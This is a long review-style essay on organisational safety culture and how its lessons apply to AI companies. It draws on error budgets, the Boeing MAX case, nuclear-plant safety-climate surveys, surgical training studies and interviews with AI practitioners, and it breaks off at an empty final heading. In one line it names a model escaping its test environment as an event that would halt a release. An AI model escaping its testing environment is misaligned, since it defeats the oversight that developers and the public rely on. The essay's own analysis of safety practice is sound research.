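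Incentives agreed in advance can work for or against safety. Boeing signed a contract with Southwest that penalised Boeing if pilots needed extra training, years before anyone knew how much training MCAS would require. Kroll and colleagues see a similar bias in AI companies whose internal targets reward releases and growth. A company could instead leave time in the schedule for a failed test and pay the same bonus whether or not the launch is delayed.

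### The error budget, step by step

Large internet companies already use a rule that stops launches automatically. It comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, which Google did much to develop. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on the subject, explains how a product team and a reliability team agree on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will tolerate in a given period. For a service with a target of 99.9% over 30 days, it works like this:

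1. Product managers set the target. The service should work 99.9% of the time, so it may fail 0.1% of the time.
2. The teams convert this into minutes. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, and 0.1% of that is 43.2 minutes, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*.
3. A monitoring system that neither team controls measures the failures.
4. Developers may launch new features as long as some of the budget remains.
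5. When they have spent the budget, new launches stop and the team works on reliability.

Suppose the service fails for 12 minutes on day 3, 20 minutes on day 10 and 15 minutes on day 18. The total is now 47 minutes, which is over budget, so launches stop. If the budget always covers the previous 30 days, the first failure drops out of the count on day 33. The total then falls to 35 minutes, and launches can resume.

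*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives sample rules for a fictional game service, using a four-week period. During a halt, the team may release only top-priority and security fixes. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a review, which must produce at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. In the example above, 20% is about 8.6 minutes, so all three failures would require reviews.

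Google's explanation of why this works starts with a conflict of interest between product developers, who earn credit for releasing quickly, and reliability engineers, who earn it for keeping the service stable. Without a rule, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. With a budget, developers start asking for more tests themselves as it runs low, because they don't want to lose their next launch. Halting launches also addresses the main cause of outages, since Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of them to software changes.

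The timing of the agreement matters even more. Leaders accept the rule before they know which product it will delay, when it is easy to accept. Later, a reliability engineer only has to point out that the error budget is used up, rather than prove that the next release will fail, as Boisjoly was expected to do.

Google says the budget "removes the politics" from these negotiations. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics to the choice of target and the campaign for leaders' support. Google's own chapter says a team struggling to launch features may choose a looser target. Something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

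The case for error budgets comes mostly from people who use them. Google's chapter describes a plausible way for the rule to prevent failures, but it does not compare services that have budgets with services that don't, so it does not measure how many failures the rule prevents.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

An error budget forces a pause once enough small failures have added up, but the worst harms from AI may be rare and irreversible. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the budget would appear untouched throughout. A pause after the catastrophe would come too late, and if the company had published the model for anyone to download, it could not withdraw the copies.

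AI also has no agreed unit of failure. Minutes of downtime are easy to add together, but there is no accepted way to add up a wrong diagnosis, a leaked password and instructions for a weapon. Google's chapter describes a smaller version of this problem, in which an address book that fails to display some pictures is a nuisance, but one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger may justify taking down the entire service. Monitoring software also cannot detect many AI failures, such as the hospital model wrongly clearing patients who fall ill months later.

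High reliability does not make a system safe, which is the first lesson Dobbe took from Leveson. A chatbot could answer 99.99% of requests promptly and still give harmful advice in many of those answers.

A leader can usually override the rule, too. Thurgood's policy sends disputes about the budget to the chief technology officer. Kroll and colleagues say leaders often keep an override, but that the culture of site reliability engineering deliberately discourages its use and requires a review afterwards. A later review is reasonable for a website, where a bad decision causes an outage that the leader can learn from. If the harm is irreversible, the review may come too late to protect much. An AI company could require written reasons and notice to the board before the override takes effect.

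An error budget is useful for AI mainly because it commits a company to stopping at a set point. Companies can set limits on things they can count before serious harm occurs, such as crashed test runs, overdue repairs and near misses. For some events, such as a model escaping its test environment, the sensible budget is zero, so a single case would halt the release. A zero budget is closer to safety engineering, which Kroll and colleagues distinguish from site reliability engineering because it tries to avoid defined losses altogether instead of accepting the right amount of failure.

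### Can a company's own rule survive competition?

A company with all these tools might still abandon them when a rival is about to launch. Boeing had procedures, experts and a regulator, but it still put heavy pressure on its staff to keep up with Airbus. Kroll and colleagues write that markets which reward speed and scale can overwhelm even well-designed safety practices. They also report critics' view that self-regulation without enforcement becomes symbolic compliance, in which firms publish voluntary codes but change little.

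The disagreement is partly about costs. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking its own rule, *c* what breaking it costs the company internally, *F* the penalty an outside authority would impose, and *q* the chance that the authority catches the violation. A company that considers only money will break the rule when *G* exceeds *c* + *qF*. Suppose an early launch is worth $50 million, the internal cost is $5 million, and the authority catches half of all violations. The penalty then has to be more than $90 million to deter the company.

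Competition raises *G*, but a company can raise *c* by committing in advance, for example through a written promise to customers or a rule that executives lose their bonuses if they override a stop. Kroll and colleagues add that leading AI experts are in such demand that they can leave firms they consider careless. This puts pressure on firms only if enough of these experts care about safety and have somewhere better to go. Despite competition, companies do sometimes delay or shelve a model at their own expense.

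A firm may willingly bind itself to safe practice when this serves its long-term interests, as avoiding outages and lost data does. Kroll and colleagues say that the nuclear power, chemical, aviation and finance industries changed when they recognised that their survival depended on safe practice. They argue that the constraint has to come from outside when safety conflicts with a firm's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones. Unlike a private promise, a law also stops rivals from launching early, which reduces what a company gains by cheating.

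Outside enforcement can also fail, as it did with the MAX. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of the staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. A regulator in that position struggles, as Boeing did, to turn a warning into a decision. To do better, an AI regulator would need its own access to test results, staff whose careers do not depend on the companies, and the power to stop a release.

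## Evidence from nuclear power, medicine and industry

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) lists accidents that investigators blamed partly on a weak safety culture, including the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, the *Deepwater Horizon* spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Like the cases of ignored warnings, these inquiries cover only organisations that had a disaster, so they can't show how much culture matters. To find out whether a better culture means fewer accidents, researchers have to measure culture in many workplaces, with and without accidents, and compare the scores with the accident records. Workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer accidents, but the link is modest, and some of it probably arises because accidents change the scores.

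### How a safety climate survey works

Morrow and her co-authors surveyed workers at nearly every nuclear power plant in the United States. They say they measured safety culture, although a single survey captures safety climate more directly. They began with 110 statements drawn from the industry's own principles, IAEA guidance, the regulator's inspections, earlier surveys and experts' accounts of good practice. One was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals." Workers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know.

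Researchers find confusing or repetitive statements in a draft survey partly by checking which answers rise and fall together. If workers who say their managers reward people for reporting bad news also tend to say that their managers pay for repairs, the two statements probably reflect one underlying opinion. Morrow and colleagues found nine such clusters in a random half of the responses, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, a questioning attitude and the quality of training. They cut the list to 60 statements and found the same clusters in the other half.

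A worker's survey score is the average of her answers, and a plant's score is the average of its workers' scores. These averages can hide disagreement between workers. For example, if four people in one team all answer 4, and four in another answer 1, 1, 7 and 7, both teams score 4, but only the first team agrees. Researchers therefore test whether people in the same workplace agree before treating the average as a fact about the workplace. In the nuclear survey, the overall score and four of the nine clusters passed the usual test of agreement.

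The average plant scored 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Workers' ratings of management's commitment correlated 0.98 with the overall scores, so a plant's score on one closely predicted its score on the other.

The statements about workers' own responsibility for safety were the least informative. Their scores averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship with most measures of how well a plant ran. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people rate their own attitudes to safety more favourably than those of their coworkers or employer. An AI company that asks its engineers whether they care about safety will probably hear that they do, whatever the state of its safety culture. Personal responsibility can still matter, but asking people to rate their own is a poor way to detect it.

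### What the pooled studies found

In these studies, a negative correlation means that accidents fall as the climate improves. A correlation of −0.2, as with Edmondson's furniture teams, means that climate accounts for 4% of the variation in accidents (0.2 squared). Luck, machinery, the type of work and other factors account for the remaining 96%. The difference may still be worth having. If climate scores and accident rates both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.2 means that about 56 in every 100 workplaces with a below-average climate will have an above-average accident rate, compared with 44 of those with an above-average climate.

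*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that pooled 90 studies in industries from steel and chemicals to health care. It separated the effects of individual and shared opinions of the safety climate, which earlier researchers had tended to mix. Individual workers who thought well of the climate tended to have fewer accidents, but the correlation was only −0.14 across 27 samples with 27,639 people, which accounts for 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for groups whose members shared a good opinion of the climate, at −0.39 across 13 samples with 421 groups, or 15% of the variation.

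Christian and colleagues think the group figure is higher because a shared opinion usually reflects something real in the workplace, while one person's opinion also reflects her temperament. Luck may also play a part. Suppose workers in a dangerous workshop each have a 10% chance of injury in a year, and those in a safer one have a 5% chance. Most people in both go unhurt, so an individual's record reveals little about her workshop. With 100 workers in each, the expected totals are ten and five injuries, and the difference is easier to see. The 15% therefore applies to differences between groups, and doesn't mean that climate explains 15% of why a particular person got hurt.

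Correcting for the imprecision of the surveys strengthened both correlations, which were −0.11 and −0.34 before the correction. All the studies came from peer-reviewed journals, which may be less likely to publish studies that find no correlation.

Among individuals, climate had a somewhat stronger correlation with medical and official accident records (−0.20) than with workers' own accounts (−0.13). This gives little support to the suspicion that contented workers simply give favourable answers to every question, about accidents as well as managers.

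Workers who knew more about safety behaved more safely (a strong correlation of 0.61), but knowledge had a surprisingly weak correlation with accidents (−0.11, not statistically significant). The accident figure comes from only three samples covering 461 workers, so it may be wrong. It is still a reason not to judge a safety course by its exam results alone.

Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled data from 203 samples with 186,440 people to find out what makes safe work harder or easier. Burned-out workers worked less safely, and engaged workers worked more safely. The job demands that mattered most varied by industry, but a supportive environment was the most important resource in every industry. The result gives some support to the worry that exhausted staff, such as the practitioners who press for fairness in AI, will stop giving early warnings.

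### When the accident comes before the bad score

An accident can lower a workplace's score on a safety climate survey. If shelving collapses in a warehouse and breaks a worker's leg, her colleagues may rate their managers lower in a survey a month later. A researcher who compares that survey with the past year's injuries may then wrongly conclude that the poor climate caused the accident. This reverse causation could affect a large part of the research, since only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled followed workplaces over time.

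In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) sorted studies by whether the injuries came before or after the safety climate survey. They argue that a study of past injuries tests whether injuries affect climate, although earlier researchers had usually treated both kinds of study as tests of whether climate affects injuries.

| Order of events | Samples | People or groups | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
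|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, then survey of individuals | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 | 3% |
| Injuries, then survey of groups | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 | 8% |
| Survey of groups, then injuries | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 | 6% |

Injuries predicted a group's later safety climate slightly better than climate predicted its later injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and with so few samples it doesn't show which effect is stronger. They found only one study that surveyed individuals first and counted their injuries afterwards, so they couldn't make the same comparison for individuals.

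The bottom row matters most to a manager who wants to prevent accidents. Its correlation is much weaker than the −0.39 that Christian and colleagues found for groups, but it isn't zero, so reverse causation can't account for the whole link. The underlying results varied widely. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation could range from −0.65 to +0.18 across settings, so in a few workplaces a better climate might go with slightly more injuries.

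The order was reversed for one part of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety. This belief predicted later injuries (−0.30) better than past injuries predicted the belief (−0.22), and its link with later injuries was fairly consistent across studies. A company that can ask only a few survey questions should probably ask about management's commitment to safety.

The choice of questions can also make a survey look like a better measure of safety climate than it is. Many surveys include a question about whether the job is dangerous. Firefighters will say yes however well their station is run, so the answer reflects the job's hazards as well as the safety climate. Surveys with more of these questions had stronger correlations with past injuries, because people in dangerous jobs are injured more often. A researcher who chose a questionnaire for its high correlation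 could end up with one that mostly measures danger.

Even a survey taken before the accidents doesn't prove that a poor safety climate causes them. If a warehouse never replaces its bad shelving, the shelving may cause last year's injuries, this year's low score and next year's injuries. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study that traced the steps between climate and accidents. Groups with a better climate became more motivated to work safely, which led to safer behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate alone did not predict the following year's accidents. It may still have an effect, but one too indirect for a study of that size to detect.

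Underreporting, by contrast, may make the link between safety climate and injuries look weaker than it is. According to a US government audit that Beus and colleagues cite, up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If a better climate makes people more willing to report, as in Edmondson's hospital study, a larger share of injuries will be recorded even as fewer occur.

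### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to be a useful way to compare plants, so Morrow and colleagues used smaller problems that occur every year, such as emergency shutdowns, human errors and inspectors' criticisms. In the summer of 2010, they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take the survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These answers covered 63 sites, or 97% of the country's total. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

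These are the correlations between the overall survey score and eight of the measures. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Measure of trouble at the plant | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
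| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of oversight the regulator imposed | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across the 11 measures and two years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Each significant correlation accounts for between 7% and about 20% of the variation between plants.

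The rows for shutdowns and chemical impurities are the most convincing because those measures depend less on opinion. When inspectors link a finding to a wider problem, they are partly judging the plant's culture themselves, so that row may compare two opinions of the same thing. Each figure is also imprecise because the sample has only 63 plants. The −0.27 for shutdowns in 2011 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.02 and −0.49.

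The results for the nine clusters are even less stable. In 2010, plants whose workers rated their training more highly tended to have fewer emergency shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.46. A year later the correlation was only −0.09, so a manager who relied on the first year's results alone might have spent too much of the safety budget on training.

A questioning attitude was more consistently correlated with the number of concerns that people took to the regulator. Plants where workers saw less of this attitude had more such concerns in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go to the regulator when they lose confidence that the plant will deal with a problem itself. A rise in reports to outsiders is therefore a worse sign than a rise in reports to managers.

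Staff accidents, the outcome in most of the pooled studies, had no significant link with the survey results in either year. The survey covered nuclear safety, and a plant can apparently run its reactor carefully while its workers are still injured in other ways, such as falling off ladders. For the same reason, a low injury rate is poor evidence that a company controls its larger dangers.

Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the regulator and the industry's own institute, do not claim that culture caused any of these differences. They surveyed each plant only once, so they couldn't see whether a plant's record improved after its score did. The survey also has no pass mark, because nobody has established which score counts as healthy. It may be more useful for starting a discussion. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department at a nuclear plant that responded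 to an apparent culture problem by including a survey in its self-assessment.

### Two attempts to make surgery safer

Two large hospital studies tested cause better by changing how staff worked and measuring whether fewer patients died, but they reached different results.

The US veterans' health system trained its surgical teams to brief one another before operations, review them afterwards and challenge a colleague when something looked unsafe. Some hospitals received the training before others. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily and colleagues, 2010) compared trained sites with untrained ones and found that surgical deaths fell further at the trained sites.

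The untrained sites matter because surgery tends to improve anyway. Suppose deaths per thousand operations fall from 20 to 16 at trained hospitals and from 20 to 18 at untrained ones. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of two lives saved per thousand operations by the training, whereas the trained hospitals alone would suggest four. The comparison still isn't as good as a randomised trial, since hospitals that were ready for training early may have differed in other ways, and a hospital that starts with an unusually bad year will probably improve whatever it does.

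Ontario required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, a short set of points that the team confirms together at fixed moments in an operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patients treated before and after hospitals adopted the checklist and found no significant fall in deaths.

The checklist may still have saved lives despite that result. Suppose a study compares 100,000 operations before a change with 100,000 after it, and 1% of patients normally die. Each period would have about 1,000 deaths, but chance alone could make the totals differ by nearly 90. If the change prevented 50 deaths, the study would usually miss it. Many surgical patients also die of the illness that brought them to hospital, and these deaths, which no checklist can prevent, make a real improvement harder to detect.

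The most likely reason the results differ is that the two programmes changed different things. Team training gave staff practice in speaking up and listening to each other. A mandate can guarantee that someone completes the checklist, but a tired team can tick every box without paying attention. Manheim expects AI audits to have the same problem in companies that don't already care about safety. The studies also used different designs, since the veterans' study compared trained hospitals with untrained ones and the Ontario study compared results before and after the mandate. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the researchers measured deaths rather than what happened in the operating theatre.

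Even the veterans' result does not isolate the effect of culture. A briefing may save a patient because a nurse mentions that the blood hasn't arrived, without changing anyone's values. This hardly matters to a hospital that keeps holding the briefings, but anyone who wants to copy the programme needs to know whether the briefing alone is enough or whether they must also persuade surgeons to welcome a challenge from a nurse.

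### What carries over to AI

The finding about managers is the most likely to apply to AI companies. Workers' opinions of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries across many industries, and this measure isn't specific to any one hazard. An engineer can judge whether her director delays a launch after a failed test about as well as a machinist can judge whether his foreman stops the line for a broken guard.

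The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI. In the pooled studies, the people who answered the survey were usually the ones who might get hurt, so they had a strong personal reason to notice danger and to follow the rules once managers supported them. When an AI model misses a tumour or helps a criminal, the victim is usually a stranger to the team that built it. A team could have a good climate for its own safety and still be indifferent to everyone else's, so a survey of AI teams would have to ask specifically about harm to outsiders.

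Nuclear plants also share definitions that AI companies lack. An emergency shutdown means the same thing in Georgia as in Michigan, and plants have reported such events to the same regulator for decades. Morrow and colleagues point out that few other industries have comparable data. There may be no past cases of the harm that AI companies most want to prevent.

There are also too few leading AI companies for this kind of statistical analysis. With 63 plants, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With 13, the threshold is about 0.55. Morrow and colleagues mention a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations whose correlations were in the expected direction but not significant. With seven AI companies, the threshold would be about 0.75, almost twice the strongest of the pooled group results. A ranking of companies by safety culture could therefore show whether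 the better ones cause less harm only if the effect were very large.

Teams are a more promising unit to study, since one large company may have a hundred of them. The company could survey each team twice a year and have auditors count faults in a random sample of the team's work. Repeated surveys would show whether a poor safety climate comes before the faults or after them. The company should not tie bonuses to the survey scores, because teams would quickly learn to give the answers that earn a bonus.

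Checklists and drills suit known hazards, as Manheim noted, so surveys of nuclear workers can check whether they follow procedures. An AI team may follow every procedure and still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A questioning attitude is therefore probably more important than compliance for an AI team, though studies of power plants cannot show how much more important.

Every plant in the nuclear study also had licensed operators and the same powerful regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors record faults, and the commission can increase its oversight of a plant in steps, up to ordering it to shut down. Because the study compares better and worse cultures only among supervised plants, it can't show what a good culture achieves where no outside body can stop the work, which is closer to the position of many AI developers.

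## Evidence from ordinary AI development teams

Most AI developers work without an inspector who can stop a release, so whether anyone looks for dangers depends largely on them and their managers. Since 2019, researchers have studied how this works in practice, usually by interviewing a couple of dozen developers or fewer. Interviews can explain why someone overlooked a risk or kept quiet about it, but not how often that happens. People who agree to take part also tend to care about the subject already.

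### What developers count as a risk

For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people in Finland who were building three prototype health-care systems. One system looked for signs of social marginalisation, one helped to diagnose memory illnesses, and one gave directions inside buildings. None of the teams had discussed how its system might affect people. The developers considered only physical harm relevant, and thought their systems could not cause any. One admitted that the marginalisation tool might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it".

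The diagnostic team passed responsibility to the user. People could take its test without supervision, and the developers thought it was enough to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. Someone who takes a memory test alone and does badly may well act on the result anyway.

These developers worked hard to keep their code free of errors and their data secure, and they had established methods for both. They could also think of social harms, but they had no method for dealing with them and nobody required one. The marginalisation team understood its algorithms in depth, as its project formally required. The other two teams had no such requirement and used other companies' components without knowing how they worked.

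*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of six people at five companies, found the same gap between belief and practice. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not take ethics into account.

Later work suggests that the narrow view of risk has partly survived. Ruster's 2025 review lists perceived neutrality among the barriers to responsible practice, meaning the belief that someone who makes a pipe is not responsible if it becomes part of a gun. The review also describes start-up developers who set aside their ethical concerns because they were only building a prototype, even though early versions shape the final product. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that some developers, when asked broadly about AI safety, answered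 with concrete technical failures. Their answers cover more than physical injury, but a developer who equates safety with the absence of malfunctions may miss the harm done by a system that works as designed.

### Who does the looking

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the industry's name for efforts to prevent harm from AI systems. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. One said that raising such a new subject at work prompted the question "Whose job is this?"

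In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models nearing release. These are some of the clearest reports in this research of staff finding a risk before launch and getting their employer to change something. The volunteers were unpaid for this work and sometimes risked their careers by doing it. Otherwise, most companies acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some staff used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

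By 2022, more companies had official programmes, but the work still often fell to a few enthusiasts. Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations between April and June 2022 for *It is currently hodgepodge*. One programme manager called the self-appointed enthusiasts "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could pick the issues that mattered for their own product, and designers and user researchers could lead as well as engineers. However, the enthusiasts had to fit this around their normal work, and two people eventually gave it up.

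In other companies, management chose the values and passed them down. One engineer imagined that the discussions had happened "above my pay grade", because the ethics had already been cleared by the time the project reached them. This arrangement spares engineers extra work, but it also removes their reason to look for ethical problems. The people who know the model best implement a list that others wrote before seeing the finished system.

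Practitioners in different roles also disagree about what a value requires. A team working on a finance product wanted to be transparent, so it added many explanations of how its model reached its results. User feedback then showed that too many explanations made people trust the feature more than they should, and the team's user researcher had to tell the others. Someone overseeing a health model worried that if it correctly predicted a higher disease risk for an ethnic group, a colleague applying a fairness rule without the medical context might think it was biased. In both cases, the team needed someone with knowledge that the model's builders lacked, and needed to listen to that person. Varanasi and Goyal found that practitioners had invented ways to start these conversations, such as acting out an adversary's role or holding office hours, but that values with no business case or benchmark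 still tended to lose out.

Most developers do not take up responsible-AI work on their own initiative. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reach them with vivid stories of harm. Participants thought critically about these stories but only skimmed plainer ones, and one was surprised to realise that they had not really considered whether their own system was fair. Afterwards, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, another had changed nothing, and a third had told the company's responsible-AI team about the stories but had not yet acted on them. Vivid stories can apparently motivate developers to examine their systems for harm, but developers still need time to do it.

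### Why the launch usually wins

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events in 2022. They approached more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the study probably missed some of the most sensitive cases.

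The ethics staff generally found their colleagues agreeable, but they had no authority to require a change, while managers set launch dates and controlled the money. A former engineer said that no vice-president would defend the ethics team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Staff who got involved at the design stage reported better experiences, which is some evidence that early warnings are easier to act on as well as cheaper.

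Performance targets made it even harder to win an argument. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to show that making the product less engaging would cost less than leaving it alone. This required solid evidence linking the platform to real-world harm, which he never saw anyone produce while he was there. He was in much the same position as Boisjoly, who had to prove that the shuttle would fail. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it.

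Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individual workers to bear the risk of speaking up. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would one day find a serious problem shortly before a launch and have to become a whistleblower with "no protections in place". Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. One woman of colour said the people most committed to the work often belonged to marginalised groups, and she felt she had to speak up whenever something terrible was happening.

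A director outside the ethics teams gave a very different account. He had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and said that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. As on Edmondson's hospital wards, a low number of reports did not mean that problems were rare.

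Ruster's review describes another study, in which software engineers identified many ethical concerns without a checklist but lacked the power to resolve them. Some feared for their income, their future employment or their visa. Both authoritarian workplaces and some friendly ones made it hard to object, and some engineers found it easier to raise concerns when they worked remotely and had fewer social ties to their colleagues. Members of a friendly team therefore may not raise concerns, because they may want to protect their friendships as well as their jobs.

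Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference where 13 small groups discussed the problem of power in an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels the right to veto a system, with nobody able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were probably readier than most managers to accept such a veto. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

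### Hazard analysis for safety and for show

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could fail. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people and interviewed eight about the practice. They found formal methods mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people saw the work as slow, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about one could make them culpable.

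Interviewees thought culture could help. One had worked for a company where employees could submit a paper describing a possible failure and received a bonus if the failure later occurred. This gives people a reason to look for possible failures, but if the company heeds the warning and fixes the fault, the failure never happens and the author may get nothing. It would be better to pay for any warning that an engineer confirms, whether or not the failure occurs.

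Culture could also hinder safety work. A consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff. Another interviewee said engineers withheld details from a safety team they considered insufficiently technical. A third reported that colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers may know the most about how people will use a product. The accounts of the bonus scheme and the analysis done for show each come from one person, so they are evidence that such things happen but not that they are common.

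Even willing teams struggled to fit the analysis into their schedules. One participant had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's timeline. Another said that as soon as you finish reviewing an AI system, you have to start again, because the system has changed.

### When the company takes charge of the risk

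Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, interviewed 19 software practitioners between April and August 2024 about using AI tools at work. The risks they discussed were mainly to security and privacy, such as a developer pasting confidential code into a chatbot. Eleven thought the company should manage these risks. One said that when it does, "I don't feel as concerned about their existence".

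In 2019, a developer of medical AI told Vakkuri and colleagues that strict regulation made people at the firm think about ethics "even less". The researchers concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethical issues, which is hard to reconcile with that remark.

This complicates the simple view that sharing responsibility more widely makes more people watchful. A company that takes charge of a risk can have the same effect as the extra bystanders in the seizure experiment. However, people who worry less don't necessarily take less care. The developer who felt less concerned also said that he was bound to think about the risks of AI tools when doing groundbreaking work. A company can also protect people better than their own anxiety would, for example by providing an internal tool that keeps confidential code on the company's network.

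The reassurance may be unfounded. Pan and colleagues found only one company with a written code of conduct that covered AI, while most relied on informal reminders. Twelve of the developers paid little attention to the risk warnings in the tools. A company that takes over a risk should therefore tell its staff what it now checks, what it still expects them to check, and whom to tell if they notice a problem. One remark about pasting code cannot show whether developers also become less alert to the harm their own products do to other people.

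### Psychological safety in software teams

*Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies of software teams. It reports that psychological safety is associated with better team performance, higher job satisfaction and better software, partly because people discuss problems and admit mistakes. One of the studies found that several team practices strengthened psychological safety, including collective code ownership, in which the whole team is responsible for all the code. This finding is the closest software research comes to showing that joint ownership helps people speak up, but a team can share responsibility for its code without feeling responsible for the people its product affects.

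The 28 studies also have weaknesses. Most of the quantitative ones asked the same people about both their team's psychological safety and its results. Santana and colleagues found no study that combined answers from different groups of respondents. Edmondson's furniture study had found a weaker link between psychological safety and results when outside managers did the rating. Only one study in the review tried to improve psychological safety, and the outcomes reviewed do not include how soon teams found dangers.

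Speaking up is harder in software work partly because criticism made in code review often stays in the project's history for others to read. One study in the review found that developers with high psychological safety tended to take their questions to teammates, while those with low safety preferred outside sources. An AI assistant is now a convenient outside source. It may give a nervous developer a good answer, but her team won't learn that she had a doubt.

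### AI assistants move security to the review

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report the most direct observations of developers at work in *From Preventive to Reactive*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them program with an AI assistant. The tasks contained security problems not mentioned in the instructions.

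One task was to write the part of a website that lets users update their profiles. In one session, the assistant's code took the user's identity from the request instead of from a secure record of who had logged in, so anyone could edit another person's profile by altering the request. The developer noticed this immediately. A second developer, working on a different task, asked the assistant whether there were any other security concerns, and it raised a type of attack he had not considered. The other 12 developers either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. With so few people, a success rate of two in 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%.

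Bappy and colleagues report that none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first instructions to the assistant, although elsewhere in the paper they say that 12 did not. Either way, most left it out minutes after being interviewed about security. Several knew about the relevant dangers, so ignorance does not explain the omission. The researchers argue that developers used to think about security while writing code and now tend to leave it until they review the assistant's code.

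Review can catch flaws, but it comes later and competes with the deadline for time. Suppose an assistant would normally produce ten flaws, clear security instructions would prevent half of them, and review catches 60% of the rest. Two flaws get through with the instructions and four without them, even if the review is equally careful. It may well be less careful, given that one participant admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools".

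Neither developers who learned to program before AI assistants nor those who learned with them did reliably better. Some developers had devised their own precautions, such as limiting what the assistant could do, reusing detailed instructions, and asking at the end about remaining security concerns. Their employers and tools did not support these habits, so each developer had to remember them. A company could easily automate the question about security concerns.

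The sessions may exaggerate the problem. One participant said he would not have accepted the same result in his actual job, and newer assistants may add some protections without being asked. The interview beforehand probably made the problem look smaller, because it reminded everyone about security.

### Which steps the evidence supports

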